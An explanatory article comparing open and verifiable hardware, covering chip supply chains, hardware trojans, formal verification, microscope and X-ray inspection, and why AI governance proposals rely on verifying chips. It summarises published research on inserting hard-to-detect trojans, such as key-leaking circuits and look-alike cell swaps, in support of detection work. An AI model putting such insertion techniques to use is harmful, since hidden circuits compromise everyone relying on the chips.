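# Open hardware and verifiable hardware: how they differ, and what each offers AI safety

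## What do "open hardware" and "verifiable hardware" mean?

Open hardware is hardware whose makers publish the design files under a licence that lets anyone study, make, modify and sell it. Verifiable hardware lets someone who does not trust its maker or owner check a claim about it, such as that a chip contains no hidden circuit or that a rented server is running the software its operator promised.

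Open hardware and verifiable hardware are easy to confuse because openness and verifiability nearly coincide in software. Once programmers publish a program's source code, an outsider can read it, compile it and confirm that the result is identical to the file on her own machine. With a chip, a factory makes it from a design, several companies handle it before it reaches the buyer, and comparing the finished chip with the design usually takes laboratory equipment. Whether a published design helps someone who doubts a particular chip depends a good deal on what she doubts about it.

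### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do. A processor's specification includes its instruction set, the list of basic commands that programs can use. Designers routinely publish the instruction set because programmers need it to write software for the processor. Someone who tampers at this stage writes a weakness into the specification, and every later step reproduces it.

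Engineers next write the chip's logic as register-transfer level code, or RTL, which looks much like a computer program. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a guide to chip supply chains from a blockchain research organisation, gives a one-line example with four inputs, in which the output F is true unless A and B are both true or C and D are both true. The RTL usually has one owner, who can publish most of it, but not the blocks licensed from specialist suppliers, such as the memory controller. Anyone who can edit the RTL can insert a hardware trojan (a malicious change to a circuit), for example by adding a few lines that leak a secret key.

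Software then converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. It converts the netlist into a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. To produce the layout, the designer needs a process design kit, a set of files from the factory describing the building blocks its machines can print. Openness mostly stops at this point, because the kit reveals how the factory works and factories keep it secret. Their confidentiality agreements also cover any layout made with the kit, so a company that owns every line of its RTL may still have no right to publish the layout. The design software is closed too, and licences cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year. During these steps, a corrupt contractor or a doctored tool could add circuitry that isn't in the RTL.

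The factory uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. Publishing the masks would reveal the layout, so both are kept secret. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who has edited masks himself, writes in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on his own site, that chips remain surprisingly malleable even after the designer has sent off the final layout. Some trojans add no transistors and instead alter the dopants, the impurities that determine how each patch of silicon conducts.

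Other firms test the finished chip and seal it in its package, and Flashbots counts as many as ten parties who may have access to it between the factory and the buyer. They have many opportunities to swap or alter the chip, but there is little to publish at this stage beyond records of who held it and when. Huang's suspects include couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers. He also describes an attack that needs no inside access, in which someone buys a product, tampers with it, puts it back in its original box and returns it to the shop, which sells it to someone else.

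### Firmware, hashes and signatures

The last layers are software. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and controls its parts; the operating system and applications load after it. The software's owner could publish all of it but often doesn't. When Huang and a colleague, Sean Cross, built an open-source laptop called Novena, they found that every modern computer has to run several closed firmware files before it can run the user's own code. An attacker can change firmware without altering the silicon, but some firmware is stored in read-only memory at manufacture, so any flaw in it is permanent.

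Software is much easier to check than silicon because files can be hashed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. In the bunniestudios essay's example, a long file has the fingerprint "cat-mouse-panda-bear", and changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint to "peach-snake-pizza-cookie". Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing only the fingerprints.

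A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a number from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key produced the number and that the file has not changed since.

Together with reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, these tools let a few experts review code for everyone. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and an ordinary user can rely on other people's review of it because she can use the hash to check that her copy matches the code they reviewed. Huang complains that hardware has no equivalent of the hash.

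Chips use the same tools on their own firmware. The root of trust is the small part of a device that holds its secret keys and starts the chain of checks on everything loaded later. In remote attestation, the root of trust hashes the firmware at start-up and signs the result, so that someone elsewhere can compare the hash with a known-good reference value.

Attestation depends entirely on the chip's key staying secret. According to Flashbots, it is common practice to generate the key outside the chip and burn it in. Whoever does this can keep a copy and use it to forge reports from a secure machine that does not exist. Examining the chip under a microscope would not reveal the copy, because copying a key leaves no mark on the silicon. Some designs therefore have the chip generate its own key from electrical noise.

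### What counts as open

The usual definition of open hardware is the Open Source Hardware Association's (OSHWA) *Open Source Hardware (OSHW) Definition 1.0*, which adapts rules that Bruce Perens and the Debian operating system's developers wrote for software. Anyone must be free to study, modify, distribute, make and sell the design, or hardware based on it. The licence may not exclude any group of people or any field of use, including nuclear research. If the licence covers only part of the design, the publisher must state which part in the documentation, so an "open" product can have closed parts.

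The rule on file formats matters most for chips. It requires publishers to release the files that an engineer would want for making changes. Deliberately obfuscated files do not qualify, and neither do intermediate forms that resemble compiled code, such as print-ready artwork for the copper on a circuit board. A company that released a chip's layout but withheld the RTL would presumably fail this test, because engineers edit the RTL and tools generate the layout from it. However, someone checking a finished chip under a microscope would find the layout more useful, so the files needed to modify a design differ from those needed to check an object against it.

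None of the definition's twelve criteria concerns whether a particular object matches the published files. If anything, the definition separates the design from products based on it, because anyone who makes a product from an open design must state clearly that the original designer did not manufacture or guarantee it.

That fits the movement's motives, which were more about collaboration than suspicion. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) describes why the physics laboratory CERN wrote an open hardware licence. CERN engineer Javier Serrano said the effort came from well-intentioned envy of colleagues who wrote Linux software and could draw on a huge community that shared its work.

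Chips vary widely in how much of their design is open. At the least open level, only the instruction set is open, and RISC-V is the best-known example. Any company may build a processor that obeys the RISC-V commands, and Huang has urged the US government, in a letter to President Biden, not to restrict the sharing of the technology. But the instruction set specifies only how the processor must respond to each command. The circuit that carries out the commands can stay secret, even in a chip sold as RISC-V. Flashbots reports that the best closed RISC-V processor designs far outperform the open ones.

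Other designers publish the RTL and keep the layout closed, as the security-chip project OpenTitan does. This compromise with the factories lets the designer use a modern production line and lets outsiders read the logic and look for mistakes.

A few chips are open down to the layout, which is drawn from an open process design kit, but they have to use old manufacturing technology. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a figure in nanometres, with smaller figures for denser chips. The most advanced factories are at about 2, while the open kits that Bellemare lists, from SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and the German research institute IHP, range from 90 to 180. Flashbots estimates that the gap between 130 and 28 nanometres alone can make a twentyfold difference in cost and a five- to tenfold difference in power and speed. Nobody today could come close to building a competitive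 AI accelerator, a chip specialised for training and running AI models such as a data-centre GPU, with a fully open layout.

### Verifiable as to what?

Calling hardware "verifiable" is incomplete without saying which claim can be verified. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely the statements are to be true, and notes that this is looser than mathematical proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls the party trying to convince someone of a claim the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. A claim about hardware may concern the design, the physical chip, the state of a device, or the work that the device did.

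Design soundness is the claim that the design does what its specification says and contains no hidden function. For example, an engineer might check from a payment chip's RTL that no sequence of inputs can make the chip put its secret key on an output wire. Chip engineers usually mean checking design soundness when they say "verification", and they do most of it before any chip exists. They simulate the design by running it in software on chosen inputs, and they use formal verification to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input.

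*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and Alam, 2026) surveys how language models now speed up this work, from identifying which parts of a design need protection to planning the tests. Its worked example is NVDLA, an AI accelerator design that Nvidia released as open source. An engineering paper can describe such a design as verified without anyone having examined a physical chip.

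Manufacturing match is the claim that a physical chip contains the circuit in the design and nothing else. Huang (2023) describes a simple check in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so he shone it on the backs of finished chips and photographed the structures inside with a lightly modified digital camera. A buyer could look in such a picture for a block of circuitry that is not in the design.

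Device state is the claim that a particular device is genuine, untampered and running known firmware and software. Before a hospital uploads patient records to a rented cloud server, for example, it might want assurance that the server's processor really comes from the stated maker and has the firmware version that the hospital's security team approved.

A workload claim is about which computations someone ran. For example, an AI company might claim that it trained a model using fewer arithmetic operations than a treaty's limit. Checking the device's state is not enough to verify this, because a genuine accelerator with approved firmware can run forbidden training as well as permitted training, unless the firmware records or restricts what runs.

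Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A factory can insert a trojan into a chip whose design is flawless, and a chip that matches its design exactly can still have a back door if the design included one. Bellemare therefore treats secure design and faithful manufacture as separate assumptions that users of today's secure processors have to make, along with several more about the keys.

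How much a Verifier must check depends on whom she distrusts. If she trusts the designer, she can assume the design is sound and focus on manufacturing. Much of the research on hardware trojans starts from this assumption. Baker and colleagues consider a much harder case, in which a government coordinates the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against an outside Verifier. She then cannot skip any checks by trusting one of those parties.

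### Why AI safety researchers care

That harsh case comes from AI governance. Brundage and colleagues started with a domestic version of the problem. AI companies had published nonbinding ethics principles, and outsiders often could not tell whether a company was following its own. A developer willing to be careful also had no good way of knowing whether competitors were cutting corners. The remedies they proposed included security features for AI accelerators and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

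The stakes are higher between states. Baker and colleagues argue that a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot confirm that its rivals are doing the same, since limiting it alone could put that government at a disadvantage. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, apply similar reasoning to the two leading AI powers, which verification could help to cooperate on a wider range of risks.

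Chips attract attention because training the most advanced models takes so many of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and observe that such agreements rely largely on controlling hardware. Seven of the eight would use on-site inspectors, and four include verification mechanisms built into the chips. The proposals are mostly meant to establish a workload claim, with the other three claims serving as support for it.

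### Four devices

Real products fall into every combination of open and closed, verifiable and not, provided that one says which claim is at issue.

The Novena laptop is open from the circuit boards up, but its owner would have to destroy its main chips to check that they were manufactured as designed. Huang's later project, Betrusted, is a pocket device for private messages and passwords that gives up most functions so that its owner can check more of the hardware. Its keyboard is only switches and wires, which the owner can inspect by holding it up to a light, and the transistors in its black-and-white display are large enough to inspect with a USB microscope. Its processor's silicon is closed and much harder to inspect.

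Intel's SGX is a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Its design is closed, but a remote user who trusts Intel can check the device's state without trusting the operator. The controller chip in an ordinary colour display also has a closed design, with millions of transistors, and according to the bunniestudios essay, even an open version would need destructive inspection.

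| | Verifiable | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Betrusted: manufacturing match of the keyboard and display | Novena laptop: manufacturing match of the main chips |
| Closed | Intel processor with SGX: device state, if the Verifier trusts Intel | Colour-display controller chip: design soundness and manufacturing match |

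## What can be learned from a published design, and what cannot?

A published design helps most with checking whether the design is sound. Anyone with the RTL can read it, simulate it and try to prove properties of it, without asking the company that wrote it and before any chips are made. But these checks cover only the design files, so they can't establish whether the chip in someone's server matches them.

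### Simulation and proof

Reviewers can start by reading the code, and an experienced engineer will notice a suspicious block or a carelessly handled error. But hundreds of engineers may have worked on a chip, and no reviewer can keep track of everything it might do. Reviewers therefore simulate the design and compare its outputs with the specification. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a 2013 workshop for chip engineers and software researchers, describes companies simulating billions of states, which is still a tiny sample. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers can receive 2¹²⁸ different pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

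Formal verification avoids testing each input separately by treating the inputs as unknowns. The engineer writes down a property, such as "the output always equals the product of the two inputs". A tool combines the circuit and the opposite of the property into one logical formula and searches for values that satisfy it. If it finds some, they are a counterexample that shows exactly how to make the circuit misbehave. If it can show that none exist, the property holds for every input. A variant called bounded model checking needs less computation. It covers every input but only for a set number of clock cycles (the ticks that keep a chip's parts in step), so it can miss a fault that takes longer to develop.

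Chip companies were already using formal methods heavily by 2013, according to CCC and SRC. They proved, for instance, that a processor's floating-point addition followed the industry standard, and that the netlist did the same thing as the RTL. They seldom proved that the RTL matched the specification, because the specification was usually hundreds or thousands of pages of prose with gaps and ambiguities.

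Many of those designs were trade secrets. Formally verifying a design requires the design files, which the maker has whether or not it publishes them. Publishing them lets others attempt the verification too. The buyer of a closed processor has to take the maker's word that a proof exists and that it covers the properties she cares about. With an open processor, she can attempt her own proof or hire someone to do it. For example, a German research project called HEP largely proved that VexRiscv, an open RISC-V processor, functions correctly, according to RISC-V International's *Research consortium sets standards in the field of open source hardware*.

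### Looking for a function that nobody asked for

CCC and SRC complained mainly that nearly all this effort goes into checking that the chip does what it was designed to do, and very little into checking that it does nothing else. Engineers can show that an adder adds by comparing it with a definition of addition, but to show that it does nothing else they must rule out every unwanted behaviour, and specifications don't list those. Early design documents are often deliberately vague about security so that engineers can choose how to build the chip.

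A small trojan with a rare trigger illustrates the difficulty. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) present an AI assistant that runs verification tools on designs users upload. To demonstrate it, they hid a trojan in an S-box, a part of the standard AES encryption circuit that replaces each byte of data with another according to a fixed table. When three particular bytes arrive in a row, the trojan sends out the secret key through a status light, one bit per clock cycle for eight cycles. Until then, the circuit behaves as it should.

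Three bytes are 24 bits, so random data has a 1 in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) chance of setting off the trojan on any given cycle. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, this is low enough to get past routine testing. A much longer test might catch the trojan, since a billion random cycles would set it off about 60 times, but someone would have to be watching the status light. An attacker can also choose a longer sequence. Each extra byte makes the trigger 256 times rarer, and at sixteen bytes no practical amount of random testing will find it.

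VeriChat could find the trojan because it had the RTL. A syntax check found nothing. VeriChat then converted the RTL into gates, counted the flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and found seven that a plain S-box does not need. Next, a language model wrote a simulation that sent the exact three-byte trigger together with a known key, and the status light leaked the key. Finally, the model wrote a formal property requiring the light to stay off after the trigger, and the solver returned a counterexample. The formal check took three attempts because the first two included other properties that also failed.

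It was an easy case. As Help Net Security points out, the team found a trojan that it had planted itself, and one of the extra flip-flops was named "trojan_armed", which no attacker would choose. Seven extra flip-flops also stand out in an S-box, though they presumably wouldn't in a whole processor. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are old models, and newer ones would probably cope with code that has fewer obvious clues.

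A reviewer who doesn't know what she is looking for can try to prove a more general property. CCC and SRC give the example that secret data entering at one point never reaches a particular low-security output, which can be proved without a full specification. That proof would have caught the leak through the status light. But an encryption chip's main output has to depend on the key, so the property needs an exception there, and a trojan can use the exception. A commenter on bunniestudios imagines a chip that, on seeing one particular input, outputs the key in place of the next encrypted message. To rule that out, the reviewer has to prove that the output is always the correct encryption. Even then, the chip could leak secrets through its timing or power consumption.

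### Bugs in open designs

A published design can still contain mistakes that nobody has found. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) describes a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of test programs and compares a processor's behaviour with a reference. The fuzzer found five previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source processors and two in a commercial one, the BA51-H. Two of the five were in CVA6, an open RISC-V processor, and concerned the order in which it handles the bytes of a number. Both scored 7.5 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. The fuzzer also found bugs that others had already reported but nobody had fixed.

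The count of five against two isn't a fair comparison of open and closed designs, because researchers can examine the open ones much more easily. The result does show that serious mistakes can remain in published designs for some time.

Reusing open designs can spread bugs. *ReFuzz* (2025) describes a bug in Rocket Core, an open processor, which counts certain instructions as completed when it should not under the RISC-V specification. Two other open processors, BOOMV3 and BOOMV4, have the same bug because they use the same module. Being able to reuse other people's work is one of the main attractions of open hardware, and one fix should also work for all three processors, provided that their maintainers adopt it.

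### How an audit reaches the user's copy

Huang's 2019 essay on bunniestudios is about what happens to reviewers' work after they finish, even if they have found everything there is to find. He begins with software, where an expert's audit carries over to the user's own copy.

Software developers keep the source in a system such as Git, which hashes each change together with the hash of the change before, so rewriting an old change alters every later hash. They compile the source into a program, sign its hash and put the program on a server that nobody needs to trust. If the build is reproducible, an auditor can repeat it to check that nobody added anything to the program that isn't in the source. Making a build reproducible takes work, because compilers tend to include things like the date in their output. After downloading the program, the user's computer checks its copy against the signed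 hash.

The check works best right before the program runs. If a user checks a file when she downloads it but runs it a week later, an attacker can alter it in the meantime. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a talk at a hackers' congress, Huang, Cross and Marble (2019) add that where the check happens matters more than the delay, because a check is useful if the copy checked is the copy that runs.

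A chip can be altered or replaced anywhere in the supply chain between being checked and being used. Git protects an open chip's design files as well as it protects software, and the factory can test chips before they ship. But many people handle the chip after that, and the buyer has no hash to compare when it arrives. The most detailed inspections either destroy the chip or need an X-ray source the size of a building, so they happen in a laboratory, and a chip that survives has to be shipped again before anyone uses it.

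Checking a sample doesn't help much either. Huang's team once manufactured a thousand robot-controller boards, and about 3% failed testing. Each failed board contained an unqualified engineering sample of one chip. Someone had removed the "ES" marking from these samples and mixed them in with good chips. A buyer who inspected 20 boards from such a batch would have about a 54% chance of seeing only good ones (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). If an attacker had altered one server in a thousand, a sample of 20 would miss it 98% of the time.

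This point is stronger for swapped chips than for altered masks. A change to a mask appears in every chip the factory prints from it, so one careful inspection might be enough. But an attacker willing to pay for extra masks could alter only some of the chips, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes. *TPAD* (2015) also considers a factory that makes a limited number of trojaned chips alongside clean ones.

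Software checks can't make up for any of this, because they run on the same hardware. A chip can be designed to return a false hash so that bad code passes the check.

### Is open hardware "precisely as trustworthy" as closed?

Huang concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy" as closed hardware, meaning that he has no inherent reason to trust either. He is right about manufacturing match (whether a chip matches its design), at least for a complex chip that nobody is going to inspect. Buyers of open and closed processors both receive a sealed package and depend on factories and couriers they can't watch. Huang calls even the complete masks of a modern processor meaningless to a buyer who has no practical way to compare them with her chip.

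The conclusion is too strong as a statement about hardware in general, and Huang's other remarks are milder. In the same essay he grants that an open design can be more correct, and in the talk he calls openness necessary but not sufficient for trustable hardware. His example is Spectre, a family of flaws in the shortcuts processors take to run faster, which can let one program read another's secrets. If outsiders could see how the shortcuts work, they might be able to switch them off while running sensitive code.

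Honest mistakes like Spectre matter because most buyers are more likely to suffer from a bug than from a trojan. CCC and SRC also thought bugs were the more likely problem, partly because companies already test their chips vigorously. Buyers who worry about both still benefit if outsiders have removed some of the bugs. Publication also lets people inspect the design who have no contract with the maker and no stake in its sales.

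*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a study of attacks by chip factories, found that a public specification makes it easier for an attacker to work out which part of a chip to alter. The added risk is probably small, because the factory has the layout anyway.

The most obvious omission from Huang's conclusion is that a published layout gives later inspectors something to compare a chip with. Without one, a person looking at microscope pictures of a chip can't easily tell which circuits belong there. The masks that Huang calls meaningless would be useful today to a government laboratory that can afford to destroy a few chips, and they would become useful to ordinary buyers once someone invented a cheap enough way to inspect a chip.

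### Trojans that leave the design files unchanged

Several research groups have demonstrated trojans that no review of the design files could catch, because the attacker adds them afterwards. Yang and colleagues began with the OR1200, an open-source processor, and assumed that its designers had verified it and produced a perfect layout. Acting as a dishonest factory, they then added a tiny circuit in an empty spot, as small as one gate in a chip of about 100,000. A program that produces a certain pattern of activity triggers the circuit and gains full control of the processor. The team fabricated the chip, and the attack worked. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at six temperatures, never triggered it. The circuit relies on a gradual buildup of charge, which tools for checking digital logic don't model, so reviewers couldn't have simulated it properly with those tools even if they had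 known about it.

Perez and Pagliarini (2021) found in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* that one factory employee with the finished layout and ordinary design software could add a trojan that leaks encryption keys in a little over an hour. The employee would only need to recognise the chip's encryption circuit, not understand the whole chip. Their test chip contained four encryption circuits with trojans, and the attack succeeded on every sample they tested.

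In 2013, CCC and SRC considered trojans harder to insert at the factory than during design, and less likely. These results cast some doubt on the first claim, since the insertion took only an hour. The second may still be right, because the attacker needs access to the factory's files or equipment, while a design passes electronically between many companies. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that trojans are rare than it would be for most crimes, because a trojan with a rare trigger is designed to go unnoticed.

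An inspector could compare a chip with its published layout to look for tampering, but might miss some changes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) took finished layouts of Ibex, an open RISC-V processor, and replaced two or three standard cells, the ready-made gates that design software arranges on a chip. In simulation, the altered processor gave every program the highest privileges. They didn't manufacture it, but the replacement cells look almost or exactly the same as the originals in the kind of microscope image they studied.

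Designers can remedy this by telling their design software to avoid easily confused cell types. Avoiding nine such types made the 28-nanometre version of the chip only 0.013% larger. An attacker could still use those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything that belonged in the design. If the designers published the layout, an outsider could confirm that they had taken this precaution.

### Closed design tools

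A chip's layout depends on the design program, its version, its settings and the factory's design kit as well as the RTL, so publishing the RTL alone does not supply the layout. If the tools and kit are closed, an auditor can't rebuild the layout as she could rebuild a program from its source code, and she may have only a description of the chip's logic to compare with the physical chip.

Most chips are in this position. By most estimates, three companies (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA) have 75 to 90% of the market for design software, according to NLnet's *How Public Investment Has Grown Open Silicon*. Factories also require a final check with a proprietary program before manufacturing a chip. Until 2019, every commercially relevant design kit was secret. This held back open tools, because programmers couldn't legally publish the code that made their tools work with a secret kit.

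Closed tools give an attacker another way to tamper with a chip. Design software processes the whole chip design, including any circuits meant to detect trojans, so a malicious tool could place a trojan where those circuits would miss it. *TPAD* proposes processing the main circuit and the detection circuit separately, so that no tool has the complete design. Similarly, a corrupt compiler can add a back door to a program whose source code is clean, as Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture that another commenter on bunniestudios mentions.

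A reviewer may not have to trust a design tool if she can check its output. Where no open tool exists, the *EDA Toolchain Survey* from Cryptech, an open-hardware project, recommends comparing how the design functions before and after the black-box tool processes it. An equivalence checker makes this comparison by proof. NLnet describes an open one, Kepler Formal, which confirms that two versions of a design do the same thing even after someone has rewritten one. It compares only logic, though, so it presumably wouldn't detect an addition like the charge-storing circuit in the OR1200.

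Software that optimises a circuit can remove a designer's security measures even when nobody has tampered with it. It deletes whatever looks redundant, and security measures often look redundant. For example, a chip may do the same calculation twice to detect interference, and the software may delete the second calculation. RISC-V International reports that the HEP project extended its design language to stop tools from deleting such steps.

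HEP also designed a prototype security chip using only free and open tools, down to the layout file, and the German institute IHP manufactured it (Henkes, Reith and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating an open source hardware approach*). With the same files, versions and settings, an outsider could in principle rerun the tools and check whether they produce the same layout. That is about as close as a chip design comes to a reproducible build, but the check covers only the layout file, not the manufactured chip.

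People disagree about whether open tools are safer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Concerns Weigh Down Open-Source EDA*, one critic objects that anybody can contribute to an open tool and could slip in a vulnerability. *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain*, from OpenROAD, the project behind the best-known open layout tool, argues that users can inspect the code to make sure it doesn't add trojans. The critic's worry also applies to closed tools, where a dishonest employee could slip in a vulnerability and outsiders couldn't inspect the code.

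The larger obstacle is that open tools are not yet good enough for many chips. *Open EDA Tools general version* (Martínez-Rodríguez, Pustakhod and colleagues, 2026) still identifies major gaps between open and commercial tools. Engineers have used OpenROAD for commercial chips down to 12 nanometres, but the open design kits cover only much older technology, so the factory's confidentiality agreement would normally cover a 12-nanometre layout, whichever tool produced it.

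Even a published layout may be incomplete. Huang, Cross and Marble explain that factories ask designers to leave blank spaces for certain blocks, which the factory fills in just before production. These blocks are usually memory, because a factory's memory design is a valuable trade secret, but they can also be the fuses that store a chip's secret keys. The factory then splits the drawing into several masks, corrects the shapes so that they print properly and patches any defects. An inspector with every file the designer published would still have nothing to compare some regions of the chip to, and these can include the region that holds the keys.

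## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

An inspector can check a chip against its layout fairly well if the chip comes from an older production line and she can destroy it. Methods that leave the chip working give a much coarser picture. Nobody has yet shown how to check every transistor in a leading AI accelerator.

### Grinding the chip away and photographing it

A scanning electron microscope forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons over a surface. It can show the transistors in even the newest chips, but only if they are at the surface, and in a finished chip they lie under many layers of wiring. Inspectors therefore polish or etch the chip away, destroying it, and photograph what they uncover. According to Flashbots, a precise microscope can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

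The best test of this method is a contest that Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran on four real chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre technology (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023). A "red team" made ten changes to each chip's layout file, and a "blue team" had to find them. The red team edited the files because manufacturing chips with real trojans would have been expensive. This still tests the method, because an inspector sees the same mismatch whether the chip or the file has changed.

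The logic on these chips consists of standard cells in rows, with blank filler cells in the gaps. On each chip, four of the planted changes were working cells where the file had filler, and six were cells of a different type from those in the file. The 40 changes were scattered at random among 3.4 million cells.

The cells are in the bottom layer, so the blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the cells from below, without stripping off the wiring. Software stitched the photographs together, lined them up with the layout and cut out a picture of each cell. It checked for added cells by searching areas that should have held only filler for vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright spots. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the file.

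| Technology | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised false alarms, many caused by dust or debris, but these matter less than the three misses because a person can look through a few hundred suspicious pictures. The software needed another two to five hours per chip.

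All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, and it wasn't clear whether the images or the cells caused them. In *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's press release about the study, team member Steffen Becker predicted that machine learning could probably find them. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker, found them in the same images using geometry. They worked out the usual via positions for each cell type from 50 examples, which cancels out most of the noise. They then checked whether any other type matched a given cell better than the type in the file. This method missed none of the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65-nanometre one.

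The changes in the contest were easier to detect than a real attack would be, though, because the red team picked its replacements at random and an attacker would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cell types in the 28-nanometre library that do different things but have the same pattern of vias. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one. Many of the closest matches were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. The backdoor they designed for the Ibex processor relied on swaps like these. A sharper picture of the vias wouldn't reveal such a swap, since the patterns are the same.

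Changes to the dopants are harder still to detect. Huang lists them as invisible to electron microscopes, while Flashbots reports that destructive inspection has detected them. Both are partly right. Dorschel and colleagues explain that some microscope techniques reveal differences in doping, but using them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which inspectors need to find these changes, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

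The areas in the contest were also tiny, between one and two square millimetres, whereas a large AI accelerator measures roughly 800. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need nearly three and a half years to photograph a single layer of the accelerator, and the accelerator's smaller features would require higher magnification. Inspectors could divide the work among many microscopes. A change to the masks would appear in every copy of the chip, so to look for one, inspectors could also photograph a different part of each of several chips.

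### X-rays

X-rays can in principle show the wiring and the transistors together without cutting into the chip. But the kind used at airports shows little more than the size of the chip and the wires connecting it to its package, because silicon is nearly transparent to those X-rays.

X-ray ptychography gets much more detail. The instrument moves a narrow beam across the sample in small steps and records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then works out what structure would have produced all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes an experiment that imaged a chip made with 22-nanometre technology at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres.

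*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used a 16-nanometre chip scanned at the Swiss Light Source, where researchers had reported a resolution of 19 nanometres. The reference image took 2,000 scans, but some details of how the layers were stacked were still ambiguous because the X-rays came in at an angle.

The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, and one of few in the world. Laboratory machines are more convenient but produce much less sharp images. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial X-ray tools for chips typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The study's laboratory setup could image 160-nanometre features in a chip. That resolution is useful for finding faults in the thicker wiring but far too coarse for transistors.

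An inspection method described as "non-destructive" can still leave the chip unusable. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) applies the term to a tabletop X-ray method because the measurement can be repeated, even though the chip stops working during preparation. The method could therefore suit an investigator, but not someone who wants to put the inspected chip in a server.

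Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are the most pessimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they write that there is no known non-destructive way to image a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. The ptychography results don't refute this, because they come from small regions of chips.

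Chip size is now a bigger obstacle than resolution. Flashbots notes that the closest wires on a "2-nanometre" chip repeat about every 20 nanometres, so each wire and each gap is about 10 nanometres wide. That is finer than either of the resolutions above, but Aidukas and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, imaged a small piece of a commercial chip at about 4 nanometres. A whole 800-square-millimetre chip would need more than 3 trillion pixels for each layer, even at 15 nanometres per pixel. The Oxford team is therefore right about whole leading chips for now, although better X-ray sources and faster software could change that. The team also accepts that inspectors can reliably image chips with a single layer and much larger features.

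### Infrared light and electrical tests

Huang wanted a check that owners could do themselves on a chip already soldered into a product. His infrared method, IRIS, uses wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, at which silicon is becoming transparent but an ordinary camera sensor still detects a little light. He removed the infrared filter from a camera, lit the back of the chip with two small LEDs, and used exposures of several seconds because the image was dim. An earlier study used an instrument that costs roughly a million dollars to take similar pictures.

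Each pixel in Huang's sharpest photograph covers about 1.1 micrometres, close to the limit for that wavelength. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the gates blur together. But the large blocks are clear enough that Huang could count the memories and the circuits that connect the chip to the outside, and estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns. The photograph mostly shows the lowest layer of metal, and the wiring beyond it is not visible.

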